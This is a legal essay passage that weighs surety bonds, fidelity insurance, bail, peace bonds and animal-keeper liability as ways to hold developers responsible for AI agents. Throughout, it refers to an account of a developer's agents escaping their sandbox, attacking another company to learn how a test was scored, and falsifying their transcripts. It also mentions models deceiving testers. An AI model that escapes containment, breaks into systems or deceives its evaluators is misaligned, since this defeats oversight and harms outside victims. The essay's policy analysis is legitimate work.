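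A court would probably not let a surety keep a premium for a promise that was worthless from the start. But if the court enforced the promise, the guarantor would owe the debt in its own right. The Restatement gives a surety no right of reimbursement where the principal lacked the legal capacity to take on the obligation. The guarantor would therefore have given an indemnity, whatever the document was called.

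*The Agent Economy*, a proposal for agents that trade on blockchains, tries to give the surety something to recover.

*The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that agents post cryptocurrency as collateral. An insurer that had paid a victim could recover the money from this stake or from the agent's sponsors or auditors. Like the $87,737 in the Seaway case, the stake would cover a loss only up to its own amount. Somebody would also have to fund the stake, and would then be in much the same position as a person who pledges property for another's debt, whom section 2787 of the California Civil Code counts as a surety.

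*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that an agent's owner may die while the agent keeps running, or may hide behind an anonymous company. It treats such cases as a reason to give the AI some legal status. That status would let a surety sue the AI, but the surety would recover nothing unless the AI also had assets. Delaware's proposed AI company would give a surety a better chance of recovering money, since it could owe debts and would have to hold some capital.

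For now, a true surety needs a developer or deployer as its principal. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a system that attaches every obligation to a legal person, does not register agents without a clear owner, and withdraws the authority of any agent that loses contact with its owner. *Delegation Rights* (2026) suggests that providers of high-risk agents might have to buy insurance or post a bond before certification. Providers would also be responsible for keeping logs, obeying a user's decision to revoke an agent's authority, and keeping the agent within its permitted scope. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) draws on American agency law, which makes people liable for carelessly selecting, training or supervising those who act for them, and suggests a comparable rule for companies that design, deploy and supervise AI agents.

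Duties like these suit a bond better than a general promise that an agent will do no harm, because an auditor can check whether a company kept its logs without waiting for a court to decide who caused a loss. But a bond guarantees only what the principal owes, and the surety can normally use the principal's defences. If American law does not require OpenAI to compensate Hugging Face, a surety for OpenAI's legal liabilities would not have to pay either. The bond would help only if OpenAI had first taken on a wider duty, perhaps as a condition of a licence.

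### When the model or the deal changes

A surety can be released even from a valid bond. Section 2819 of the California Civil Code frees the surety if the creditor changes the principal's obligation without the surety's consent. The Restatement frees the surety completely only if the change makes the risk fundamentally different. If Talbot and Cates had agreed to add three storeys to the condominiums, Transamerica could have objected that it had not guaranteed the taller buildings.

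AI models change much more often than building plans. Suppose a deployer has a bond on its customer-service agent. A month after the surety signs, the developer retrains the underlying model, and the deployer lets the agent issue refunds from a bank account. The risk may now be much greater, but the deployer owes the same duties as before and the obligee has altered nothing, so section 2819 probably does not release the surety. The surety has a better argument for release if the obligee is a regulator that relaxed the terms of a licence to allow the refunds.

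A surety may also escape liability if the principal's identity changes in a way that significantly raises the risk, according to *Guarantor's Defenses*, a chapter on Delaware law. If the model were the principal, every retraining could start a dispute over whether it was still the same model. If the deployer were the principal, the question would arise only if the business merged or changed hands. The deployer would remain responsible for every copy it runs, though ten thousand copies could exhaust the bond's penal sum much faster than one. If a thief ran a copy, the bond would pay only if the deployer were itself liable, for example because of poor security.

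Sureties often waive some of these defences in advance, as Transamerica did. A bond on an AI deployer could list the changes the surety accepts. But a surety that agreed to unlimited retraining would be guaranteeing the conduct of models that nobody had yet built or tested, which is hard to reconcile with expecting no losses.

A surety also has a defence if the obligee concealed important facts. Under the Restatement, the obligee must tell the surety about facts that materially increase the risk if it has reason to think the surety does not know them and has a reasonable chance to disclose them. With AI, the principal usually knows most about the danger, but its lies do not normally release the surety from a promise to an innocent obligee. A regulator may also know a good deal. If California accepted a bond on OpenAI without telling the surety about the 80-odd losses of control that the company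 allegedly reported to the state, California might be unable to collect.

Victims who settle with the deployer could also lose their claim against the surety. Hulse explains that a creditor who releases the principal also releases the surety, unless the release preserves the surety's rights against the principal or shows that the creditor intends to keep its claim against the surety. Lenders usually have the guarantor waive this rule. Unless the bond contained a similar waiver, a small business that accepted a deployer's first offer and signed a standard release could unknowingly give up its claim on the bond.

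A continuing guarantee covers a series of future dealings, such as everything a shop buys on credit from a wholesaler. The California Civil Code's *Continuing Guaranty* (2010) lets the guarantor revoke it at any time for future transactions, unless the guarantor is still receiving something in return for covering them and does not give that up. After revoking, the shop's guarantor answers for goods already supplied but not for later orders. What counts as a future transaction is less clear for an AI agent. If a deployer launches an agent in March and the guarantor revokes in June, the agent might still leak medical records in September. The guarantor will say that the leak came after the revocation, and the victims will reply that the agent was launched before it.

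The bond should state in advance whether the surety remains liable for harm that occurs after revocation. It could cover all later harm from agents launched before the revocation, but then the surety would never know when its risk had ended. Or the regulator could require the deployer to withdraw the agent as soon as cover ends, but this assumes that someone is still able to withdraw it.

### Fidelity bonds

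The closest existing guarantee of an agent's conduct is probably the fidelity bond, which protects an employer against dishonest employees. Despite the name, it is a form of insurance. The Supreme Court of California described it as a contract between two parties, the insurer and the employer. The employee makes no promise, so in this respect an AI could take the employee's place more easily than it could take the place of the principal in a suretyship.

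Employee dishonesty insurance covers less than its name suggests. *Solving the Jigsaw Puzzle of Employee Dishonesty Claims* (Dandelles, 2023) traces how policies that once covered "any" dishonest act changed after courts found the word "dishonest" open-ended. According to Social Security Administration guidance (2014), modern policies typically require that the employer lose money and that the employee gain financially or directly benefit someone else. Such policies may also exclude payments the employer owes to outsiders. *Key Issues with Employee Dishonesty and Employee Theft Coverage* describes a case in which a lender compensated other financial institutions and claimed the money back from its insurer. A federal court in Utah held that the compensation was not a direct loss, because a fidelity bond is not liability insurance.

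A bond of this kind would have been almost useless after the attack on Hugging Face. The main victim was an outsider, and the agents wanted clues about how a test was scored, which is hard to describe as a financial gain. It would also be hard to prove that an AI had been dishonest in the sense the policy requires, although some of the agents did falsify their transcripts.

Cover for an employee also ends when the employer discovers dishonesty. The policy in *Larson v. Peerless Insurance Company* (1962), from the Court of Civil Appeals of Texas, ended cover for an employee's future acts "immediately upon discovery", by a director or officer who was not involved, of any fraudulent or dishonest act. This gives employers a strong reason to stop a dishonest employee from handling money. But the Louisiana Supreme Court (1932) held that an employer may make sure that an employee is dishonest before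 reporting him to the insurer.

Such a clause would raise the question of who at OpenAI knew what. The insurer would argue that cover ended in May, when one team noticed agents getting onto the internet. OpenAI could reply that no officer had yet discovered any dishonesty, or that its staff were still working out whether the behavior was a bug.

Copies of a model share the same trained parameters, so misconduct by one is evidence about all of them, whereas an employer learns little about other cashiers when one steals. An insurer could therefore argue that one copy's misconduct ended cover for every copy. Bloomberg Law Reports' *The Termination Provision in Fidelity Insurance Policies* (2023) describes a split between courts over dishonesty that a manager knew about before the policy started. A federal court in Wisconsin counted only what managers learned during the policy period, while a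 New York appeals court held that cover for the employee ended the moment the policy began. Developers and outside researchers publish examples of models deceiving people, so under the New York rule a careful customer who read them before the policy started could have no cover.

### A $1 billion bond

Suppose a deployer with assets of $1.5 billion obtains a bond with a penal sum of $1 billion. A state agency is the obligee, and the bond guarantees that the deployer will pay any court judgment for harm that its agent causes. Each payment by the surety reduces the remaining sum.

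The agent first causes losses of $200 million. The victims win in court, the deployer delays payment, and the surety pays them in full. The surety then recovers the $200 million from the deployer, along with its expenses. If the deployer resists, the surety can enforce the victims' judgments itself, because it has paid the whole debt. The deployer has borne the loss, as it should, and now has about $1.3 billion. The bond has $800 million left.

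Before the surety can withdraw, the agent causes losses of $5 billion. The surety pays its remaining $800 million, or 16 cents for each dollar lost. Even if the deployer hands over everything it owns, that adds only another 26 cents, leaving the victims $2.9 billion short.

The surety has a right to reimbursement, but American bankruptcy law generally puts that claim behind the victims' claims until the victims are paid in full. It cannot use subrogation either, because it has paid the whole penal sum but not the whole debt. It therefore loses $800 million. At the rate that Talbot paid in 1989, a $1 billion bond would have cost about $7 million, so the surety would need more than a hundred such premiums to make up the loss. If the bond had named the agent, rather than the deployer, as principal, the surety would have had no right to reimbursement for the first $200 million either.

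## What does bail show about standing surety for someone who may flee?

Bail is the obvious model for guaranteeing an AI agent that may act where nobody sent it, because everyone knows from the start that the defendant may flee. A court releases him before trial because someone has promised that he will return, and the law gives that person unusual powers to make sure he does. A surety that guarantees a builder, by contrast, expects never to pay and can do little until the builder defaults.

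### From neighbours to bondsmen

In medieval England most men did not choose their sureties. Under frankpledge, which covered much of the country by the twelfth century, males over about 12 belonged to a tithing, a group of ten or so men or sometimes a whole village. If one of them committed a crime, the others had to produce him or pay a fine. Lords answered similarly for members of their households. The system could work without rich sureties because neighbours knew where a man slept and he usually had nowhere else to live.

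Bail for prisoners awaiting trial worked on the same principle, with friends or relatives promising to bring the accused back. In the nineteenth-century United States, many defendants were far from anyone who would vouch for them, and businesses began to sell the promise for a fee. The McDonough brothers of San Francisco are usually credited with starting the first such firm, in 1898. A bondsman today typically charges about 10% of the bail, which the defendant never gets back. According to the Prison Policy Initiative's *All profit, no risk*, the bondsman gives the court a written promise instead of cash, usually backed by a large insurance company. Gordon (2021), in *Corporate Manipulation of Commercial Bail Regulation*, cites a Justice Department finding that about half of people charged with a felony use a commercial bond. Illinois, Kentucky, Oregon and Wisconsin have banned the business,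 and very few other countries allow it.

### What happens when the defendant does not appear

If a defendant in California misses his trial while free on a $50,000 bond, section 1305 of the California Penal Code requires the judge to declare the bond forfeited in open court unless the defendant has a sufficient excuse. The bondsman does not have to pay yet. He has a grace period of 180 days, as the Supreme Court of California explained in a 2010 case, and he escapes liability if the defendant appears or returns to custody within that time. Otherwise, the court can enter judgment for the full $50,000.

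Under section 1300 of the California Penal Code, a bondsman who worries that a defendant will flee can end his liability by returning the defendant to the jailer at any time before forfeiture. An AI agent's guarantor who revokes the guarantee in June may still face risk from an agent launched in March, but a bail surety can remove the risk by surrendering the defendant.

Courts can also return some or all of the money afterwards, which lawyers call remission. Rule 46 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure allows a judge to set a forfeiture aside if the surety later brings the defendant in. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has said that the amount forfeited should bear some relation to the government's cost and inconvenience, but that after a serious breach a court may insist on a substantial amount to deter others. The forfeited money goes to the public, so if the defendant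 robbed someone while on the run, the victim gets nothing from the bond.

Many courts are bad at collecting forfeited bonds. Sawyer (2022) compiled official reports and news stories on the problem for the Prison Policy Initiative, which campaigns against commercial bail. In New Jersey, the authorities settled 1,836 forfeitures in 2013 for an average of 12.5% of the original bond. San Francisco collected $128,727 on more than $317 million of bonds over two years, though most of that money was presumably never due because the defendants appeared. Maryland did much better, with only about $300,000 still unpaid out of $36 million of forfeitures in 2010. A regulator that took bonds from AI developers would need someone assigned to collect on them.

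### On a string

A bail surety's powers come from an old idea that the defendant never really leaves custody. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Taylor v. Taintor* (1872), Justice Swayne wrote that the sureties' control of the defendant continues his original imprisonment. He said they needed no new warrant to seize him whenever they chose, follow him into another state, arrest him on a Sunday or, if necessary, break into his house. He quoted an old English report that sureties "have their principal on a string". Many states have since restricted bounty hunters, whom bondsmen hire to find fugitives, but sureties outside bail have nothing like these powers.

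Because the sureties had so much power, the court was hard on them when the accused failed to appear. Edward McGuire was charged with grand larceny in Connecticut in 1866 and released on an $8,000 bond that two sureties signed with him. He went home to New York, where state officers arrested him and handed him over to Maine to face a charge for an earlier burglary that the sureties had not heard of. He was in custody in Maine when Connecticut declared the bond forfeited. The sureties could not have produced him, but they still had to pay the $8,000.

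Swayne recognised only three excuses: an act of God, such as the defendant's death; an act of the obligee, such as the state abolishing the court where he was supposed to appear; and an act of the law. The majority read the last narrowly. It would have saved the sureties if Connecticut's own governor had sent McGuire to Maine, but New York's governor was not a party to the bond. The majority also faulted the sureties for letting McGuire leave the state and for failing to notice his arrest in New York, when they could have claimed him. Three justices dissented. Justice Field thought a surrender under the federal Constitution was an act of the law wherever it took place.

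Later courts have also been strict. The Fifth Circuit rejected the arguments of sureties who cited their defendant's kidnapping and their many efforts to recover him. Courts give more weight to the government's conduct. In 1869 the U.S. Supreme Court freed a defendant's sureties because prosecutors had agreed with him to postpone his trial without asking the sureties.

This reasoning applies fairly well to AI. A developer that let an agent out of its sandbox would be in much the same position as McGuire's sureties. It could not plead that the agent was now on a stranger's server or under a foreign government's control, because it should not have let the agent get there. It could not plead ignorance either, since the sureties were supposed to know where McGuire was.

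### Appearance and good behaviour

McGuire's sureties promised that he would appear in court, not that he would commit no more burglaries. A court knows within minutes whether a defendant has appeared, but it may take a long trial to find out whether he has behaved himself. People who want a guarantor for an AI agent are mostly worried about its behaviour.

English law had a separate instrument for guarding against future harm, the surety of the peace, which justices have used since at least 1361. William Blackstone described it in the 1760s in his *Commentaries on the Laws of England*. Someone who feared that a neighbour would beat him or burn down his house could swear to this before a justice. The justice would then make the neighbour and his sureties pledge a sum of money, which they would all forfeit if he broke the peace within a set time. The neighbour need not have committed any crime,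 but if he could not find sureties, he went to jail until he did. A surety for good behaviour worked the same way but covered a wider range of misconduct.

Canada's version is called a peace bond. A judge who finds reasonable grounds for a complainant's fear can order the other person to keep the peace for up to a year and, for example, to stay away from the complainant. The law allows sureties but does not require them. The threat of up to four years in prison for a breach probably matters more than the money pledged.

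The wider promise, to be of good behaviour, has been successfully challenged in court because it is vague. In 1993 an English court ordered two hunt saboteurs, who had disrupted a foxhunt by blowing a horn and shouting, to be of good behaviour for a year or forfeit £100 each. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Hashman and Harrup v. United Kingdom* (1999) that the order was too vague for them to know what they must not do. A bond on an AI agent's "good behaviour" would have the same defect, and an insurer would notice it when trying to price the bond, before a court did.

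How well peace bonds work is unknown. There seems to be no study of them as careful as the best research on bail. Counting breaches would not show how well they work, because many quarrels end on their own and many breaches go unreported.

American federal courts have tried to use one bond to secure both a defendant's appearance and good behavior. Rule 46 requires forfeiture if the defendant breaches any condition, and the conditions typically include "break no laws", according to the U.S. House of Representatives committee report *Bail Bond Fairness Act of 2003* (2003). A Second Circuit decision on FindLaw cites five other federal appeals courts that allow forfeiture for breaches other than failing to appear, including new crimes. The bill's sponsor asked the House why a surety should have to answer for "the moment by moment conduct of the defendant", which it cannot control. The House passed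 a later version, the *Bail Bond Fairness Act of 2007* (2007), but Rule 46 still covers any breach. The Ninth Circuit did protect sureties who had signed before a court added the "break no laws" condition.

The sponsor's objection is stronger for an AI agent, which may take thousands of actions in an hour. But bail can impose conditions that require more than appearing in court and less than general good behaviour. In *Brown v. United States of America* (1969), the Fifth Circuit held that breaking a travel restriction was enough for the activist H. Rap Brown to forfeit his bond. A travel restriction is easy to check, and the equivalent for an agent would be a list of the networks it may reach. OpenAI would have breached such a condition more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

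### Does the pledge bring people back?

Helland and Tabarrok (2004), in *The Fugitive*, used court records from 1988 to 1996 that were representative of felony cases in the 75 most populous American counties. They compared defendants released on commercial bonds with those who paid the court the full amount in cash, left a deposit of about 10%, or only promised to return.

| How the defendant got out | Missed a court date | Of those, still missing after a year |
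| --- | --- | --- |
| Promise only | 26% | 32% |
| Deposit | 21% | 33% |
| Full cash | 20% | 40% |
| Commercial bond | 17% | 21% |

These groups differ in other ways, so Helland and Tabarrok matched defendants on charges, criminal record, age and other traits. Defendants with a commercial bond were 7.3 percentage points less likely to miss court than similar defendants who had only promised to return, but did not differ significantly from those who had paid full cash bail. The effect on recapture was larger. Among defendants who missed court, those with a commercial bond were 17 points less likely to still be missing a year later than those who had given a promise, and about 26 points less likely than those who had paid cash. Paying cash may discourage casual absences, but nobody with money at stake then searches for the defendants who flee.

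Critics of commercial bail, including Justice William Douglas, argued that it gives defendants no reason to return, because they have lost the bondsman's fee either way. Helland and Tabarrok reply that bondsmen ask relatives to co-sign and pledge property. A defendant who does not fear the law may still return to keep his mother from losing her house, or for fear of her anger if she does. Bondsmen also remind clients of their court dates and write down in advance where a client works, what he drives and which schools his children attend. Bondsmen reportedly need 95% of their clients to appear to break even.

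Bondsmen choose their clients, though, and may pick people who would have returned to court anyway. Helland and Tabarrok checked for this by comparing new arrests. After matching, defendants with commercial bonds were no less likely than others to be arrested for another crime, so they do not seem to have been a safer group in general. A new arrest does not usually cost the bondsman money, so the result also suggests that he prevented only the kind of misconduct that did.

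Who catches the fugitives is also disputed. Helland and Tabarrok infer that bounty hunters bring in nearly all fugitives on commercial bonds. But a 2009 report from Jefferson County, Colorado, listed by Sawyer, found that the police located almost everyone who had missed court.

A reform in Philadelphia tested the pledge largely without bondsmen, who are less common there because defendants can leave a 10% deposit with the court. In February 2018 the new district attorney, Larry Krasner, announced that his office would stop seeking money bail for 25 kinds of offence, which made up nearly two-thirds of cases. In *Does Cash Bail Deter Misconduct?*, Ouss and Stevenson (2023) compared these cases with others before and after the change, 22,589 in all. The share of eligible defendants released on a promise alone rose by 11 percentage points. The share in jail stayed the same, because most of the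 people affected would otherwise have got out by paying $500 or less, accepting supervision or agreeing to owe the court money if they did not appear. Ouss and Stevenson could therefore study the effect of these conditions separately from the effect of jail.

Ouss and Stevenson found no detectable rise in missed court dates or new charges after the bail reform. For offences where the reform had cut cash bail but not supervision, they could rule out an increase of more than one or two percentage points in either. They suggest that many defendants come to court because they were told to, or because missing court is itself a crime. Others miss court because their lives are chaotic, and a financial penalty does not help with that. In another study they cite, text-message reminders cut missed appearances by 21%.

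Evidence from other states is mixed. In 2016 Maryland's courts told officials to set bail only to secure appearance and only at levels that defendants could afford. Over the following year, the average bail for defendants who still had to post it fell from about $40,000 to about $11,000. Jelveh and Becker, in *What Is Bail For?*, estimate that missed appearances rose by 1 percentage point from about 10% when the policy began. That is statistically indistinguishable from no change, but the margin of error also allows a rise of 3 points. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, found that missed appearances rose by 3.3 points and total time in detention fell by 43% under a Kentucky programme that released people arrested for minor offences automatically and without bail. Missed appearances may have risen partly because people in jail cannot miss court.

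These results conflict less than they seem to. Helland and Tabarrok studied felony defendants who had someone to pursue them, and the largest effect they found was on whether defendants stayed missing for a year. Ouss and Stevenson studied smaller sums and mostly less serious cases, and they counted any missed date, including those that people had merely forgotten. Terranova and Slepicka (2025), in *Financial pretrial release and innovations in outcome measurement*, separate absences that drew a formal response from the court from those that did not, as a rough guide to which were deliberate. Ouss and Stevenson's Philadelphia study has the more convincing design, because hidden differences between defendants are less likely to distort a comparison based on a policy change than one based on matching. It gives good reason to doubt that a small pledge does much by itself. It provides little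 evidence on whether a motivated pursuer helps once someone has fled, and Helland and Tabarrok's study is still the best evidence of the three on that question.

### An AI agent on bail

Bail relies on a defendant who cares about the pledge or the people behind it, a surety who can find him, and a state that can arrest him. An AI agent has no property to lose and no family to disappoint. A developer could perhaps train it to avoid forfeiting a bond, but could just as well train it not to break into other companies' systems, and the bond would then add little. Training an agent to keep its bond might also teach it to hide its breaches, much as OpenAI's agents tried to fool their scorer.

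An agent would be hard to find for different reasons than a person. A fugitive can be in only one place, needs somewhere to sleep and tends to call his family. An agent may leave detailed logs, but it can work through stolen accounts, and there may be several copies of it. OpenAI was slow to trace what its agents had done, even though it had access to its own computers and logs.

The state can have a server switched off if it knows where the server is and has authority there. A private surety would have less power to recapture an AI agent than a bounty hunter has to recapture a person. McGuire's sureties could have broken into his house, but an escaped agent will usually be on somebody else's computer, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has no exception for a surety who hacks into that computer to get the agent back.

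### A developer on bail

A developer such as OpenAI is easier to hold, because it has offices, customers and investors and could not easily disappear. It would care about losing a bond, but the sum would have to be much larger than one that would worry a Philadelphia defendant. Courts can also give the company orders and punish executives who disobey them.

Bail would be a more useful model if the developer were the surety and the agent the defendant. A bond that secured only the company's own appearance would achieve almost nothing, because nobody was afraid that OpenAI would fail to turn up in court. The developer would promise to produce the agent on demand, by halting every copy it was running and handing over the logs within, say, an hour of a regulator's order. If it failed, it would forfeit a fixed sum, whether or not the agent had done any harm. Like appearance in court, this promise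 can be checked, and a regulator could do so with drills instead of waiting for an emergency. The developer would also be able to stop the agent, at least while it stayed on the developer's machines.

Such a bond would help to stop an agent, but like ordinary bail it would pay the victims nothing. It would also start from a weaker position than bail, because a defendant is already in jail and stays there if nobody will stand surety for him, while a developer can run an AI agent without anyone's permission. Legislators could require a bond before a developer releases a model to the public, but to cover OpenAI's unreleased prototype, the requirement would have had to apply before testing began.

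## Are AI developers in the position of people who keep dangerous animals?

Bonds and bail both depend on someone agreeing to stand surety, but a person who keeps a tiger must answer for any harm it does whether he agrees or not. The law on dangerous animals is an obvious source of rules for AI agents, which also act by themselves and own nothing a court could seize. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) compares AI systems with dogs. A dog can injure someone but is an object in law, so the victim claims against its owner.

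### Wild and tame animals

The common-law rule is called scienter, after *scienter retinuit*, a phrase in old Latin writs meaning that the defendant knowingly kept the animal. Ireland's Law Reform Commission explained in a 1977 working paper that victims originally had to prove in every case that the keeper knew the animal was vicious. Judges later presumed this knowledge for wild animals such as elephants and bears, and keepers could not rebut the presumption. For tame kinds, including dogs, cattle and horses, the victim still had to prove that the particular animal tended to do that sort of harm and that its keeper knew. Once the victim had proved both, the keeper was strictly liable, as with a wild animal, even if the animal had been well fenced in.

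Courts classified animals by kind, regardless of an individual animal's temperament. *Liability for animals* (Mulheron, 2016) describes a visitor to London's Regent's Park zoo who was feeding apples to a camel when it crushed his hand in its teeth. The Court of Appeal held in 1940 that camels are domestic animals, because they carry loads for people and are not wild anywhere in the world. The visitor lost because the zoo did not know that this camel had ever bitten anyone.

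A court took the same approach to a tame circus elephant in 1957. ICLR's *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus Ltd* records that a husband and wife were appearing in a funfair booth when someone brought in a dog, which the circus had forbidden. The dog annoyed a passing elephant, which knocked the booth down and injured the wife. Mr Justice Devlin accepted that this elephant was no more dangerous than a cow, but he held the circus liable because elephants as a kind are dangerous. It was no defence that someone else's dog had provoked the elephant.

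If the law treated AI agents like elephants, a developer could not defend itself by showing that its agent had always behaved well. It also could not blame an outsider who had provoked the agent, for example by hiding malicious instructions on a web page. If the law treated agents like camels, the victim would have to find out what the developer knew.

### The modern rules

The *Animals Act 1971* replaced the scienter rule in England and Wales but kept the distinction between dangerous kinds of animal and other animals. American courts often look to another American Law Institute summary, the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Liability for Physical and Emotional Harm. Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability* reproduces its sections 22 and 23, on wild and abnormally dangerous animals.

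| | Animals Act, sections 2 and 6 | Restatement, sections 22 and 23 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous kinds | Not commonly domesticated in the British Islands, and likely when fully grown to do severe damage unless restrained, or to do damage that is likely to be severe | Not generally domesticated, and likely to cause personal injury unless restrained |
| What their keeper must know | Nothing | Nothing |
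| Other animals | The danger comes from a characteristic that the species normally lacks, or normally shows only at particular times or in particular circumstances | The harm comes from a dangerous tendency that is abnormal for the category |
| What their keeper must know | The characteristic itself | The tendency, or facts that give reason to know of it |

For an animal outside the dangerous species, a victim in England must also show that the damage was likely or, if it happened, likely to be severe. Under section 5 of the Act, a keeper is not liable for damage that was wholly the victim's fault, for damage whose risk the victim voluntarily accepted, or, in limited circumstances, for injuries to trespassers.

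Mulheron found no English case on the dangerous-species rule in the Act's first 45 years. Most of the litigation concerns horses and dogs, and the leading decision is the House of Lords' *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003). One night in 1996, something terrified three horses in a field in Devon. They broke through two fences and ran to a main road, where one of them hit Hossein Mirvahedy's car and seriously injured him. The trial judge found that the horses' owners, Dr and Mrs Henley, had not been careless.

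The Henleys knew that horses bolt when badly frightened. They argued that their horse had done nothing abnormal, because any horse might have done the same. The Lords held them liable by three votes to two. Horses do not normally crash through fences except in particular circumstances, and the majority held that this was enough to satisfy the Act.

Later courts took this reasoning further. In *Welsh v Stokes* (2007), a quiet horse that had never reared before reared and fell on a 17-year-old trainee. The stable was liable because it knew that horses do rear when they do not want to go forward and their rider cannot handle them. Under the old scienter rule, such general knowledge about horses would not have been enough.

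Judges have complained that after *Mirvahedy* almost any misbehaviour by an animal can qualify, but the courts have found some limits. Two of the three appeal judges in a 2012 case doubted that a reaction seen in fewer than 1% of horses was a "characteristic". The harm must also come from whatever makes the animal dangerous. In a 2022 case, Horse & Hound reported, the judge found that an escaped horse was probably "stationary and calm" at the time of a road collision. An older American Restatement gives the example of an escaped bear that falls asleep on the highway. The keeper is not strictly liable to a motorist who runs into it in the dark. Similarly, if a court classed an AI system as dangerous because it could hack, the developer would not be strictly liable when the system quoted a customer the wrong air fare.

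### The case for treating frontier AI as wild

The law professor Gabriel Weil wants courts to treat the development of frontier AI like keeping a wild animal or blasting with dynamite. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, an essay for Noema magazine, he argues that the questions courts ask in negligence cases are too narrow. If he ran someone over in his SUV, a court would ask whether he had been speeding or texting, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Similarly, a court would ask whether an AI developer had carried out the usual safety tests, but probably not whether it should have built the system at all.

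Nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe, so Weil thinks a developer could follow every accepted practice and still cause a disaster. Strict liability would leave the decision to the developer, which knows the most about its system and would have to pay if it judged wrongly. (He would add punitive damages for near misses, because a developer cannot pay for the largest disasters.)

Weil responds to the worry about innovation by arguing that developers would hold back only when the expected harm began to rival the benefits, which is when they should. This assumes that they collect most of the benefits through the prices they charge. If an AI system helped to cure a disease, much of the gain would go to people who had never paid the developer, while all the liability would stay with the company. Strict liability could then discourage some worthwhile work. That is a reason to subsidise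 such work, but not a good reason to leave the people it injures uncompensated.

Fairness also supports Weil's proposal. Simons (2009), in *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability*, explains that the Restatement relies heavily on the idea of reciprocal risk. Many people own dogs, so the modest risks are largely mutual, whereas the very few people who own tigers impose an unusual danger on everybody else. Training a frontier model is closer to owning a tiger because only a few companies do it, while using AI is much more like owning a dog. Simons also argues that the existing strict liability rules are narrower than their rationales justify, so a court might accept all of Weil's reasons and still decline to extend the rules to AI.

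American law on wild animals and blasting would have been of limited use to Hugging Face even if a court had treated the agents as wild animals. It covers physical harm, meaning injury to people or damage to land and tangible objects, so the company would have faced the same difficulty as in a negligence claim. Legislators who wanted the animal rules to cover break-ins would need to extend them to data and the cost of cleaning up.

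### Objections to the comparison

Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio argue in *Why Robots Should Not Be Treated Like Animals* (2018) that analogies with animals are misleading for thinking about legal liability for robots. One difference is that a developer decides what to train its model on and what to reward, while nobody designed the tiger. OpenAI, for example, deliberately trained its prototype for persistence. This difference seems to make the developer more responsible than a zookeeper, and it may be a reason to prefer product liability, which deals with things that companies make.

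*A risk-based approach to assessing liability risk for AI-driven harms* (2024) raises the separate problem that an owner may not have enough control over an AI system for strict liability to work well. But nobody fully controls an elephant either, and the law responds by making its keeper pay for the harm it does, so lack of control is a weak objection by itself. The objection is stronger where several companies each control part of the system.

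A more practical difficulty is that "AI" is too broad a category. An airline's chatbot and a hacking prototype have less in common, for this purpose, than a spaniel and a wolf. Animal law allows distinctions within a species. The English Act counts a sub-species or variety as a species, and a comment in the Restatement suggests that courts might in future consider whether one sex of a species is unusually dangerous. The Washington Court of Appeals quoted that comment in *Rhodes v. MacHugh* (2015), a case about a ram. Legislators could therefore treat OpenAI's prototype as wild, because it was very capable, ran with reduced safeguards and had no ordinary users, and treat the airline's chatbot as domestic. They would have to revise their list of dangerous systems much more often than anyone revises a list of dangerous species.

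### Safety tests as evidence of knowledge

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) proposes adapting the Animals Act to cover people who release AI agents "into the wild". It concedes that a user might escape liability if the agent had never behaved dangerously before, because the user would not have known it was dangerous. This problem arises only if the agent is treated like an animal of a non-dangerous species, because the Act makes the keeper of a dangerous species liable even if he sincerely believes the animal is harmless.

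Victims of an agent classed as tame would probably begin with the developer's own safety evaluations. Frontier developers publish these evaluations when they release a model, and some describe the model deceiving its testers or taking actions that nobody had authorised. An evaluation like that would often be good evidence that the developer knew of the danger, as a keeper might know that his dog bites. But a victim might still have to argue over whose knowledge counts, and over which kind of harm and which model the evaluation covers.

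Under the Animals Act, a company meets the knowledge requirement if an employee who had charge of the animal knew, even if its leaders did not. Irish courts had been equally generous to victims before the Act, and in one case a nine-year-old girl's knowledge of an animal was enough to make her father liable. OpenAI's leaders did not grasp the significance of what one of its teams had noticed in May, but that would not protect the company if members of the team were in charge of the agents. A fidelity insurer, by contrast, might have to show that a director or officer knew.

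The type of harm could be a bigger problem. Under the old rule, knowing that a horse kicked did not make its keeper liable when it bit someone. One Irish judge, however, held a farmer liable when his sow attacked a cow, because the sow had previously eaten some hens and so had "a taste for blood". An evaluation in which a model lies about having finished its work is poor evidence that the developer knew the model would break into another company. OpenAI's discovery in May that agents had got onto the internet from their sandboxes is much better evidence, although it did not show that they would attack anyone once there.

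Another question is whether the model that was evaluated counts as the same animal as the one that caused the harm. Copies with identical parameters probably do, but a retrained model is more like a new puppy from the same breeder. In England, however, *Welsh v Stokes* suggests that knowing how that kind of animal generally behaves can be enough. If a developer knows, even from a rival's research, that models trained for persistence tend to look for ways around a test they cannot pass, it knows of a characteristic that appears in particular circumstances.

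In American law, section 23 of the Restatement applies only to tendencies that are abnormal for the category, so it would oddly not cover deception if every developer's models sometimes deceive their testers. OpenAI's remark that every major lab has identified the same challenge would then count in its favour. The victim's best reply would be that a whole category with this tendency belongs under section 22, with wild animals such as tigers. OpenAI could answer that bulls are dangerous too, and that the law has traditionally tolerated them because farming needs them. That would be a reasonable defence of a coding assistant that many businesses use, but a weak one for an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release.

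A developer might also argue that its agent had only done what it was trained to do. In *Gloster v Greater Manchester Police* (2000), a police dog slipped its collar and bit an officer instead of the suspect. One of the appeal judges thought the Act did not apply, because the relevant characteristic was the ability to respond to training, which German shepherds always have. It would be perverse if the same reasoning let a developer avoid strict liability because the developer itself had trained the dangerous tendency into the model.

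### Would liability discourage testing?

A rule that makes liability depend on knowledge rewards ignorance. A developer that tests its models carefully and publishes the results gives evidence to people who may later sue it, while a careless rival can truthfully say it didn't know of the danger. English courts require actual knowledge, so it is not enough that a keeper ought to have known. The American phrase "has reason to know" is wider, but it usually covers what a sensible person would infer from information he already has, and it doesn't oblige anyone to investigate.

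It is unclear how much this would change what developers do. They have other reasons to test, including customers who want to know whether a product works. A similar worry about pollution led many American states in the 1990s to pass laws that kept companies' internal environmental audits out of court. Frontier developers would probably keep testing but publish less, or describe their findings more vaguely. Outside researchers and competitors would then learn less about dangers that their own models might share.

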